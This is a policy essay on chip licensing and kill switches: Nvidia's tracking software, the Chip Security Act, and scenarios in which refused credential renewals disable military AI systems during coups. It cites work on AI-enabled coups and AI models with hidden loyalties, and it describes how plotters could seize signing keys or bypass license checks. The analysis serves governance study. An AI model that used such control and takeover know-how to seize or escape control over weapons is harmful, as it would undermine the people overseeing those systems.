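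Nvidia has since built its own version, called Fleet Intelligence. It began as optional software that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Parameter reports that Nvidia says the software gives nobody remote control of the hardware. These projects are evidence that a chip can prove its identity, which a chip-specific license also requires. They provide little evidence about whether a determined owner could defeat the meter or the halt mechanism.

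### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would cover both tracking chips and "preventing those chips from booting up" without a proper export license.

The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that month, required only location checks. It left room for further measures that could include remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. A later version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let exporters use periodic inspections, or certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips, instead of an electronic check.

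A House committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November, it was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the version that both chambers would vote on. The measure would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

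If the bill becomes law, officials will be able to learn that a chip is missing but not to disable it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster therefore plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require each advanced chip to verify a license before it connects. His party will control the House by then. But Congress has spent more than 18 months on the milder bill, and a license requirement would probably meet much stronger resistance.

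The Commerce Department acted sooner, with rules that don't require changes to the chips. On 17 November 2026, it announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) adds that overseas data centers serving customers in certain countries must now identify who uses their chips.

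### The argument over kill switches

Supporters of stronger controls point to the scale of smuggling. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China. Nvidia describes the diversion of controlled products as insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. If the supporters are right about the scale, their best argument for a license is that tracking can reveal a smuggled chip but can't stop its use, because an American inspector can't retrieve it from a Chinese data center. A chip that needed a new license every few weeks would stop working when its license expired, without anyone having to reach it.

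Petrie also sees a benefit for manufacturers, which might be allowed to sell to customers that export rules now exclude. Regulators could delay licenses more widely if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities.

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued against such controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). He called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and pointed out that Nvidia's GPUs are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. As an example, he cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

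Much of this concerns secret or remote controls, but an offline license is neither, because the owner knows about it and the chip has no channel through which a hacker could send a shutdown command. Someone who stole the regulator's key could mainly use it to keep chips running. Petrie also suggests requiring several regulators, or two-thirds of them, to sign each license, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue one.

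Nvidia's argument about single points of failure is harder to answer. Ericsson's expired certificate disabled networks on two continents without any attack, and a licensing office could also fail by accident. If someone stole the regulator's private key, every chip would need firmware with a new public key before the regulator could safely issue licenses again. Owners could store licenses to get through an outage, but each extra license would also keep their chips running longer after the regulator deliberately refused to issue more.

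Nvidia's license server already stops CUDA on unlicensed virtual machines after a day, which somewhat weakens the company's position. However, Reber's statement allows for optional software that the user controls. A customer can avoid the virtual GPU license by not using that product, but couldn't avoid a license built into every advanced chip. Nvidia objects to a control that the owner can't decline, and that same feature would make the control useful against smugglers.

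Foreign customers might look for other suppliers. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator had already alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia could no longer give foreign buyers that assurance if its chips needed a compulsory license. Canada and Portugal hesitated over the F-35 because of a rumour, and chip buyers would have more reason to hesitate because American law would require the license.

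The industry has damaged its credibility on what is technically possible. Former congressional staffers say Nvidia told them in 2025 that it couldn't build location tracking and that users could easily fool such tracking, according to a Semafor report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

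On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which by then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It is now difficult to argue that tracking can't be done, but the case against a compulsory license never depended on that argument. Foster's account of the private talks covers only tracking.

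### From data centers to military systems

| Mechanism | Stage in early December 2026 | Can it stop work? | Does it need a network? | Likely military reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual GPU license | In use | Yes, on virtual machines | Yes, but a private one will do | Military data centers that use the product |
| Electronic location check | In use | No | Yes | Connected data centers |
| Offline licensing | Published design | Yes | No | Any system with a covered chip |
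| Flexible guarantees | Published design | Yes, depending on the rules | Depends on the rules | Mainly large AI clusters |

Armed forces would have good reason to refuse electronic location checks at secret sites or on moving vehicles, because the chip has to answer a signal from outside. Some drafts of the Chip Security Act would accept inspections instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says one advantage of this flexibility is that it protects offline systems.

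Offline licensing could work in many more settings, because the license is only a small file. If a chip is on an isolated network, its owner can email the chip's identification number to the regulator and carry the license it sends back to the chip by hand. Soldiers could also load a vehicle's licenses before a mission, and jamming would not stop the chips from running until the licensed allowance ran out.

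Such a license could also stop a model that its maker can't shut down, such as Claude on the Pentagon's systems. If the processors running Claude needed licenses, whoever issued them could halt it along with everything else on the same machines. An ally that ran its military AI on American chips would then depend on Washington for permission to use them, as F-35 operators already depend on Washington for mission data.

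The license requirement probably wouldn't cover most drones and missiles, at least at first. American export rules target advanced chips of the kind used in data centers, whereas a drone needs a small, light chip that draws little power. If engineers train a model in a data center and then load a compact version onto a drone, refusing the data center a license prevents the next version but doesn't disable the drone. GPUs are also used far from data centers, as in the scanners, radars and cars that Nvidia lists, so a government could extend the requirement to weapons by widening the definition of a covered chip. But it would then be relying on Petrie's tampering argument for weapons, where that argument is weakest.

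## What refused renewals could do in a struggle for control of armed forces

A government that licensed AI chips could stop a foreign army's machines by refusing to renew the licenses. Whoever issues credentials to a country's own army could stop that army's machines the same way during a dispute over who governs. There is no public record of anyone trying this in a coup or a civil war, so any account of it is a scenario based on documented mechanisms and on assumptions about equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet.

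*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why automation could make coups easier. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without their cooperation. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people with sole access to the most powerful AI.

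Refusing renewals is a cruder kind of control, because an issuer can deprive someone of working units but can't make any unit carry out its orders. The issuer gains from refusing only if it has another force that still works, or if it is content for nobody to have one.

### What a military AI system might need to keep running

An automated vehicle or a military AI model could depend on six credentials or similar supplies.

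| Item | Likely issuer | Lifetime | Effect of a lapse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity certificate | The maker, or the force's own certificate office | Years (assumed) | Other machines refuse to connect | Documented in office routers, assumed in weapons |
| Network access key | A national key authority, or an ally's | Days to weeks (assumed) | The unit loses protected radio, navigation or identification | Key changes documented, schedules secret |
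| Software signature | The maker | Years, often with a time stamp | Installed software usually runs, but new versions may not install | Documented in PCs and phones, assumed in weapons |
| Model license | The AI supplier, or the company that runs the platform | A month to a year (assumed) | The model stops answering | Assumed. Anthropic swore that it can't shut down deployed Claude models |
| Processor license | A regulator or the chip maker | Weeks to months (proposed) | The chip halts | Published design, not in use |
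| Mission data | A national data centre, or an ally's | No end date | The unit becomes less accurate and easier to hit | Documented for the F-35 |

Only the model license and the processor license would stop the AI outright, and neither has a documented use in a weapon. A lapse in any of the others would leave the machine running, but possibly isolated or out of date. How much that matters depends on what the designers programmed the machine to do without contact. A drone that acts only on freshly authenticated orders would stay idle, whereas one that keeps following its last orders might continue a mission its commander wants to cancel. Cisco's routers kept following their last instructions for 12 hours by default after losing contact.

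A unit needs all its credentials at once, so an issuer that controls only one can stop the unit by refusing to renew it. Needing every credential also makes the unit more likely to be stopped by accident. If five credentials each have a 99% chance of renewing on time, and the chances are independent, the unit has about a 95% chance of holding all five.

### How long coups last and how fast units would stop

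Powell and Thyne, who maintain a list of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, while other researchers require a month.

Failed coups suggest that anything meant to decide the initial struggle for control has to work within hours or a couple of days. An attempt in Zambia in October 1997 was over in about three hours, and one in Turkey in July 2016 lasted overnight. Guinea-Bissau's president declared an attempt finished within hours in February 2022. Benin's government crushed one within hours in December 2025, according to ThePrint. A failed coup in Burundi in 2015 lasted about two days, according to the Arsenal for Democracy blog post *Short-lived Burkina Faso coup had very little support*. Good figures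 on the typical length of an attempt are hard to find, and these cases are too few to give an average. Plotters who succeed also have to stay in control for much longer.

According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in his book *Seizing Power* that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing. Plotters therefore hurry to convince everyone that they have already won, often by taking over the main radio station.

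To see whether refused renewal could work that quickly, suppose that each unit renews only when its credential expires, and that expiry dates fall evenly across the credential's lifetime of *L* days. If the issuer then refuses every renewal, 1/*L* of the units stop each day. After *t* days, the share of units out of action is

t / L

until it reaches 100%.

| Credential lifetime | After 3 hours | After 2 days | After 7 days | After 30 days |
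|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days | 2% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 0.4% | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| 90 days | 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 33% |

With seven-day credentials, the last unit stops just as Powell and Thyne would start to call the coup a success.

Units that renew early keep working longer after refusals begin. Suppose that units renew at random moments, once a day on average, and that each credential lasts *L* days. A unit has stopped by day *t* of the refusal only if its last renewal came more than *L* − *t* days before the refusal began, which has probability e^(−(L−t)). With seven-day credentials, about 0.7% of units have stopped after two days, 14% after five and 37% after six, and the rest stop during the seventh. Frequent renewal therefore keeps the targets near full strength for most of the week before they fail rapidly.

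Refusing renewals would decide a two-day coup only if credentials lasted about a day. Such short credentials would be a poor choice for a force at war because they would often lapse between contacts. By the lapse-rate formula for random contacts, a unit that averages one contact a day would be without a valid one-day credential 37% of the time. It would need an average of almost five contacts a day to get this below 1%.

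But coups usually happen in capitals, where garrisons have good communications and nobody is jamming them. A government could give those garrisons one-day credentials without causing many accidental lockouts, and let units at the front keep theirs for months. The equipment of the troops closest to the president and parliament would then be the easiest to disable.

An issuer that plans ahead can also shorten credential lifetimes before it refuses any renewals. If units hold 90-day credentials and renew them at expiry, the issuer can hand out one-day credentials instead, and within 90 days every unit will have one, without any vehicle stopping during the change. Somebody could notice the change from the dates in the new credentials, so an unexplained fall in lifetimes deserves the same attention as an unexplained troop movement. A government surprised by a coup has no time to prepare this way,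 so the side that starts the struggle has an advantage.

### A leader starves units that refuse orders

Suppose a president orders the army to close parliament. The army has 1,000 automated vehicles. Commanders with 600 of them obey, and those with the other 400 refuse and move to protect the parliament building. Each vehicle has its own seven-day credential, and the president controls the office that renews the credentials.

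If expiry dates are evenly spread, the commanders defending parliament have 286 working vehicles after two days, 171 after four and none after a week. The president's advantage grows from 1.5 to 1 at the start to 2.1 to 1 after two days and 3.5 to 1 after four, without any fighting. If the vehicles had instead been renewing at random contacts, once a day on average, the defenders would still have 397 after two days and 380 after four. That delay may give a court, a general strike or the rest of the army enough time to settle the dispute.

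The president can cut off some units and not others only if they have separate credentials, which Ericsson's shared certificate did not allow. He also needs the cooperation of the staff in the credential office, though one administrator with the right access may be enough if credentials renew automatically. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI replacing the people whose refusal could stop a coup. Central control of credentials could weaken the same check while human commanders are still in charge, because a few technicians could help a leader sideline thousands of soldiers who disobey him.

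Refusing a unit's renewals has less effect on commanders who disobey orders by staying in barracks, since they weren't going to use their vehicles anyway. It mainly hurts those who intend to resist. They will see renewals fail before their vehicles stop, and know that their strength can only fall. This gives them a reason to attack early, so a method that looks bloodless could start a battle that waiting would have avoided.

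Refused renewals might affect many more people than the crews of the stopped vehicles. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh's interviews showed that officers are reluctant to sacrifice their subordinates for a lost cause, which helps explain why coups usually involve few casualties. A few dozen vehicles disabled in the street on the first morning could persuade many wavering officers that resistance was hopeless.

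The refusal must be visible to have that effect. A president who disguises it as a server fault can deny responsibility later, but other commanders may draw no conclusion from it. Staying silent can even make a president look weak. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, Singh said Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, looked weak because he waited 12 hours to appear on television during the attempt to remove him.

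In the Strategy Bridge review, Beth Rabinowitz doubts that controlling information affects the outcome as much as Singh thinks. Turkish plotters captured the state broadcaster and CNN Turk in 2016 and still lost. In one of Singh's Ghanaian cases, from 1967, officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. If she is right, stopping vehicles would matter mainly because it removes force, and the t/L estimate is a better guide than any effect on morale.

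A leader could also let the license lapse on an AI model that its supplier has trained to reject unlawful orders, then install a more compliant one. Testing the first model's behaviour would not protect against this, because the leader would replace the model rather than alter it. Replacement would probably be slow, judging by the six months the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude, but a leader with a second model ready could do it much faster.

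### A supplier or legislature starves a usurper

Suppose that a group of officers has already taken the capital. Their automated forces run on processors with 90-day licenses from a foreign government, which refuses to renew them. If the officers haven't stored extra licenses, they will have lost 2% of their units after two days, a third after a month, and all of them after three months.

This would be too slow to prevent the takeover, but it might influence what came next. *Electoral Reversals*, a study of elections after coups, argues that foreigners may be unable to act quickly enough to stop a rapid seizure of power, but that donors have ample time to influence a new regime while it struggles to consolidate. The study covers donors and elections, so it applies to equipment only by analogy, but the timing is similar. A foreign issuer could offer to renew for 30 days at a time while the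 officers prepared an election, and decide each month whether to continue.

The supplier would first have to decide who the usurper was. After a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and a foreign company or ministry is poorly equipped to decide which is right. The supplier would also have to know which side each unit was on. A credential that identifies a vehicle doesn't show whether its crew has defected since the last renewal. Refusing all renewals would disarm the government's defenders as well as the plotters.

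American suppliers would also face a legal obstacle at home. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause in US defence contracts requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" with its work while a dispute is pending and to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. Commercial contracts seldom impose this duty. A contractor that stops work also risks a bad entry in the government's performance records, which officials consult when they award later contracts.

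Congress and the procurement agencies evidently had ordinary disputes over money and performance in mind, not coups. But if plotters took over the Defense Department, they would also take over its contracting officers, and the clause would seem to favor them. A supplier could reply that it owed nothing to an unlawful government, but it would then need a court to agree, perhaps months later.

Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, gives some idea of how a reluctant supplier behaves. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work. Management declined, and Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, although the contract isn't public. The employees' opposition did not interrupt the existing contract, but it later led Google not to seek follow-on contracts. An attempted coup would put far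 more pressure on a company's managers than Maven did, so they might break their contract even though Google kept its own.

A legislature could have a stronger legal claim to refuse renewals than a supplier. A law might require parliament to digitally sign every renewal of the army's credentials. As in Zittrain's proposal for the UN Security Council, the default matters. A usurper could close parliament and keep the army running if credentials renewed unless parliament objected. If each renewal needed parliament's approval, closing parliament would mean that the credentials expired, and the army's systems that depend on them stopped working, on a date everyone could see in advance.

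The second rule might help prevent coups, but it would also disarm the country if parliament deadlocked or couldn't meet because an enemy was bombing the capital. Members could reduce that risk by approving a year of credentials at the start of a war, but they would lose their power over the army for that year. A usurper might also keep parliament open and threaten its members. The rule's protection would then depend on how many people have to sign and how easily armed men can find them.

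### Two forces with one issuer

Rulers who fear their own armies often keep a second force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or armed police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested it with data on security forces from many countries and 16 case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for the forces to coordinate.

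Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar approach for military AI, with governments buying it from several providers and ensuring that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Whether this works depends partly on credentials.

A country's army and national guard might buy automated vehicles from rival companies and have separate commanders, AI models and bases. But if both companies use the same processors, and one office licenses those processors, both forces' vehicles will stop working if that office stops issuing licenses. The guard's officers would still have the same reasons to resist a coup, but they would no longer have the equipment to do it. A few hundred people with rifles and old trucks might then be the strongest force in the capital.

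Two forces that depend on the same issuer for renewals can be disabled together. In a civilian example from 2018, SoftBank's Tokyo and Osaka centres failed together because they ran the same software. If two separate issuers each had a 5% chance of failing during a crisis, and the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of crises. A shared issuer with the same reliability would disable both forces in 5% of crises, 20 times as often.

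The office could also refuse renewals to only one force. The army and the guard would then no longer usefully balance each other, because the licensing office could decide which of them would win. Its director might be a civil servant little known outside the ministry.

Shared issuers can be hard to spot. Vehicles from different makers may rely on the same root certificate, cloud renewal service, or outside time signal, and a purchasing officer who counts suppliers would miss this.

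Making the two forces fully independent also has drawbacks. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), which introduces De Bruin's later book, notes that counterbalancing can breed resentment in the regular army and provoke new coup attempts. It also makes an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. Separate issuers would let both sides of such a war keep fighting. A shared issuer could in theory end the war by refusing renewals to both sides, but only if it stayed neutral, and the country would then have no automated defences until someone restored them.

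### Could armed forces get round a refusal?

Military engineers might reasonably object that no competent army would buy a weapon that stops working when a file expires. They would build it to fail open, so that it keeps working after its certificate expires, because a shutdown in battle would be worse. Armies do value reliability above almost everything, and no public document shows a crewed weapon that shuts down on an expiry date.

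This argument has two limits. Ericsson's switches failed closed although nobody wanted them to, so intending a system to fail open doesn't guarantee that it will. Failing open also works only for checks inside the machine. If another machine makes the check, as when a radio network changes its keys, a unit's designers can't make the network accept it. An army can keep isolated vehicles running by making their internal checks fail open, but automated units that need shared maps, targets and orders would still lose much of their value if the network refused them.

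The case for failing open, which means letting a weapon keep working after its credential expires, is also weaker for autonomous weapons than for crewed ones. An enemy who steals a tank needs a trained crew, but one who steals a working autonomous drone may need only its controls. Designers who worry about theft will want the drone to stop working without a current credential. The newest equipment would then be the most vulnerable to an issuer who refuses to renew credentials.

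Technicians might also bypass the check. VMware's customers did this in minutes by changing a clock, and a Dutch minister claims that his country could "jailbreak" the F-35. With enough time, a state that holds the equipment will probably get around most software checks.

Units in a coup may not have time to bypass a license check. O2 needed 12 hours to find a fix for an accidental lapse, even with the supplier's help, and a coup may be over by then. Commanders whose president is refusing their renewals would have a few days at most, no help from the maker, and perhaps hundreds of vehicles to alter. A usurper facing a 90-day license has three months, a state budget and the option of arresting the maker's local engineers. Bypassing the check locally therefore works much better against a slow foreign refusal than a fast domestic one, and would help the usurper more than the loyal garrison.

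Processors that accept only signed firmware would make both jobs harder.

The third way to get around a refusal is to seize the issuer. If coup plotters seize the radio station because it helps them coordinate, they would have good reason to seize the credential office too. Plotters who held the signing key for only an afternoon could sign credentials valid for ten years and distribute them to their own units. Even if the lawful government recovered the building the next day, it could not disable those units by refusing renewals until it replaced the key that every vehicle uses to check credentials.

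An issuer can make itself harder to take over by keeping its signing key in hardware that prevents copying, storing the key away from the capital, or requiring several people in different places to approve each signature. These precautions do little against plotters who only want to disable the other side's systems, since they can stop renewals by cutting the issuer's power. If the issuer is abroad, local plotters can't seize it, but a foreign government can then decide whose systems are renewed.

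Of these answers, failing open favours whoever physically holds the equipment, bypass favours people with time and engineers, and seizure favours whoever moves first. In a coup, the plotters may have those advantages.

### Safeguards and their costs

A country can depend less on one office by using several issuers, but the number of signatures it requires changes which danger it avoids. Suppose there are three issuers, each with a 5% chance of refusing a loyal unit or being out of action in a crisis, and a 5% chance of signing for a usurper. These figures are invented, and the example treats the issuers as independent.

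| Rule for a valid credential | Chance that a loyal unit can't renew | Chance that a usurper can renew |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer only | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 14% | 0.01% |

Requiring any two of three signatures improves on a single issuer in both respects, but it slows renewal and leaves three sites to guard. The signatories' independence is also doubtful, since plotters who can capture one office have probably made plans for the others. If all three answer to the same minister, the table does not apply. A court, a legislature and a military command would be more convincing signatories than three departments of one ministry.

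Local emergency credentials would protect units from accidents and sudden refusals. A base might keep a sealed set that runs each vehicle for 30 days. If normal credentials last seven days, no vehicle would stop in the first 30 days after a refusal, and the last would stop on day 37. Commanders who refused to close parliament would have working vehicles for a month instead of a few days. But the sealed set works for anyone who opens it, including a thief or commanders who had joined a coup. Single-use codes and an automatic alarm on opening would at least show which bases had used their emergency credentials.

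Reduced-function modes are a compromise between stopping and failing open. A vehicle with an expired credential might still drive, communicate and defend itself, but need a human decision before each shot. This would save lives if the credential lapsed by accident during a war. It may achieve little against a coup, because coups usually need little shooting, and armoured vehicles can block the road to parliament without firing. Each extra mode also adds software that engineers have to test and attackers can probe.

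Testing with the clock set forward, as SoftBank did after its failure, is the cheapest safeguard. An army would need only one vehicle and a copy of the servers it connects to. This test won't show how a vehicle behaves when an issuer refuses to renew its credentials, so the army should also block renewals for a sample of vehicles and wait for their credentials to expire. That would take working vehicles out of service, for 90 days if the credentials last that long. Few of the results are likely to become public, because they would be valuable to an enemy and embarrassing to a supplier.

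An inventory needs more than expiry dates, as Mozilla found in 2019. It should also record who can renew each credential, which program checks it, and what that program does when the check fails. A full inventory would have shown that the army and the guard in the scenario above depended on the same licensing office. But it would also give a saboteur a list of the best targets, and every software update would make it less accurate.

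### What contracts can add

A buyer can only list and replace credentials that it has a right to examine. Trope cites a 2006 report in which the Government Accountability Office found that the US Army and Air Force had lacked the technical data rights they needed for their maintenance plans on several systems, including the C-17, F-22 and C-130J aircraft. The data rights that the Pentagon usually negotiates cover installing, operating and maintaining equipment and training people to use it, but not upgrading it, so the original maker may be the only company able to do upgrades.

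In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to intellectual property in AI programmes, meant to avoid repeating this. Trope says the aim is to secure the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life, without the company that built it if necessary. These rights would also help an army whose supplier refuses to renew a certificate or licence. An army with the right to alter the software can remove an expiry check or replace the supplier's root certificate with its own, provided that it has the source code, people who understand it and the means to build a new version.

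The guide concerns rights in designs and data, which suppliers must agree to grant. Companies that also sell to civilian customers may charge much more for these rights or decline to bid. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which began within months of the guide's publication, won't have made them more willing. Trope argues that the Pentagon's threats undermined its coherent strategy.

A buyer can also ban disabling code outright. Japan's recommendation that telecoms operators bar hard-coded certificates with end dates is a narrow example, and it works because an end date is easy to define and to look for. Disabling code is much harder to define, because a license check, a safety cut-out and an anti-theft lock all stop the machine under some condition, and an army may want the last two. A more practical clause would require the supplier to disclose every condition that can stop the equipment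 and to give the owner the means to renew any credential involved. The supplier would lose a way to put pressure on customers who don't pay, and would probably raise its price.

Even a well-written ban on hidden locks works only if someone finds the code. After years of argument and a lawsuit, Newag and the researchers who examined its trains still disagree about who put the locks there. A court can award damages for a hidden lock, but a coup may last only two days, and a ruling would come too late to get the vehicles running again.

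The American duty to keep working during a dispute has the same weakness, and it ends with the contract. It also binds only the contractor, who may have no control over the most important credentials. A certificate authority, chip regulator or allied government without a contract with the Pentagon owes it no such duty. If a president orders his own government's key office to stop renewing an army unit's credentials, no supplier has broken a contract. Only the law governing that office could forbid the order, and it would be effective only if the staff were willing to obey the law over the president.
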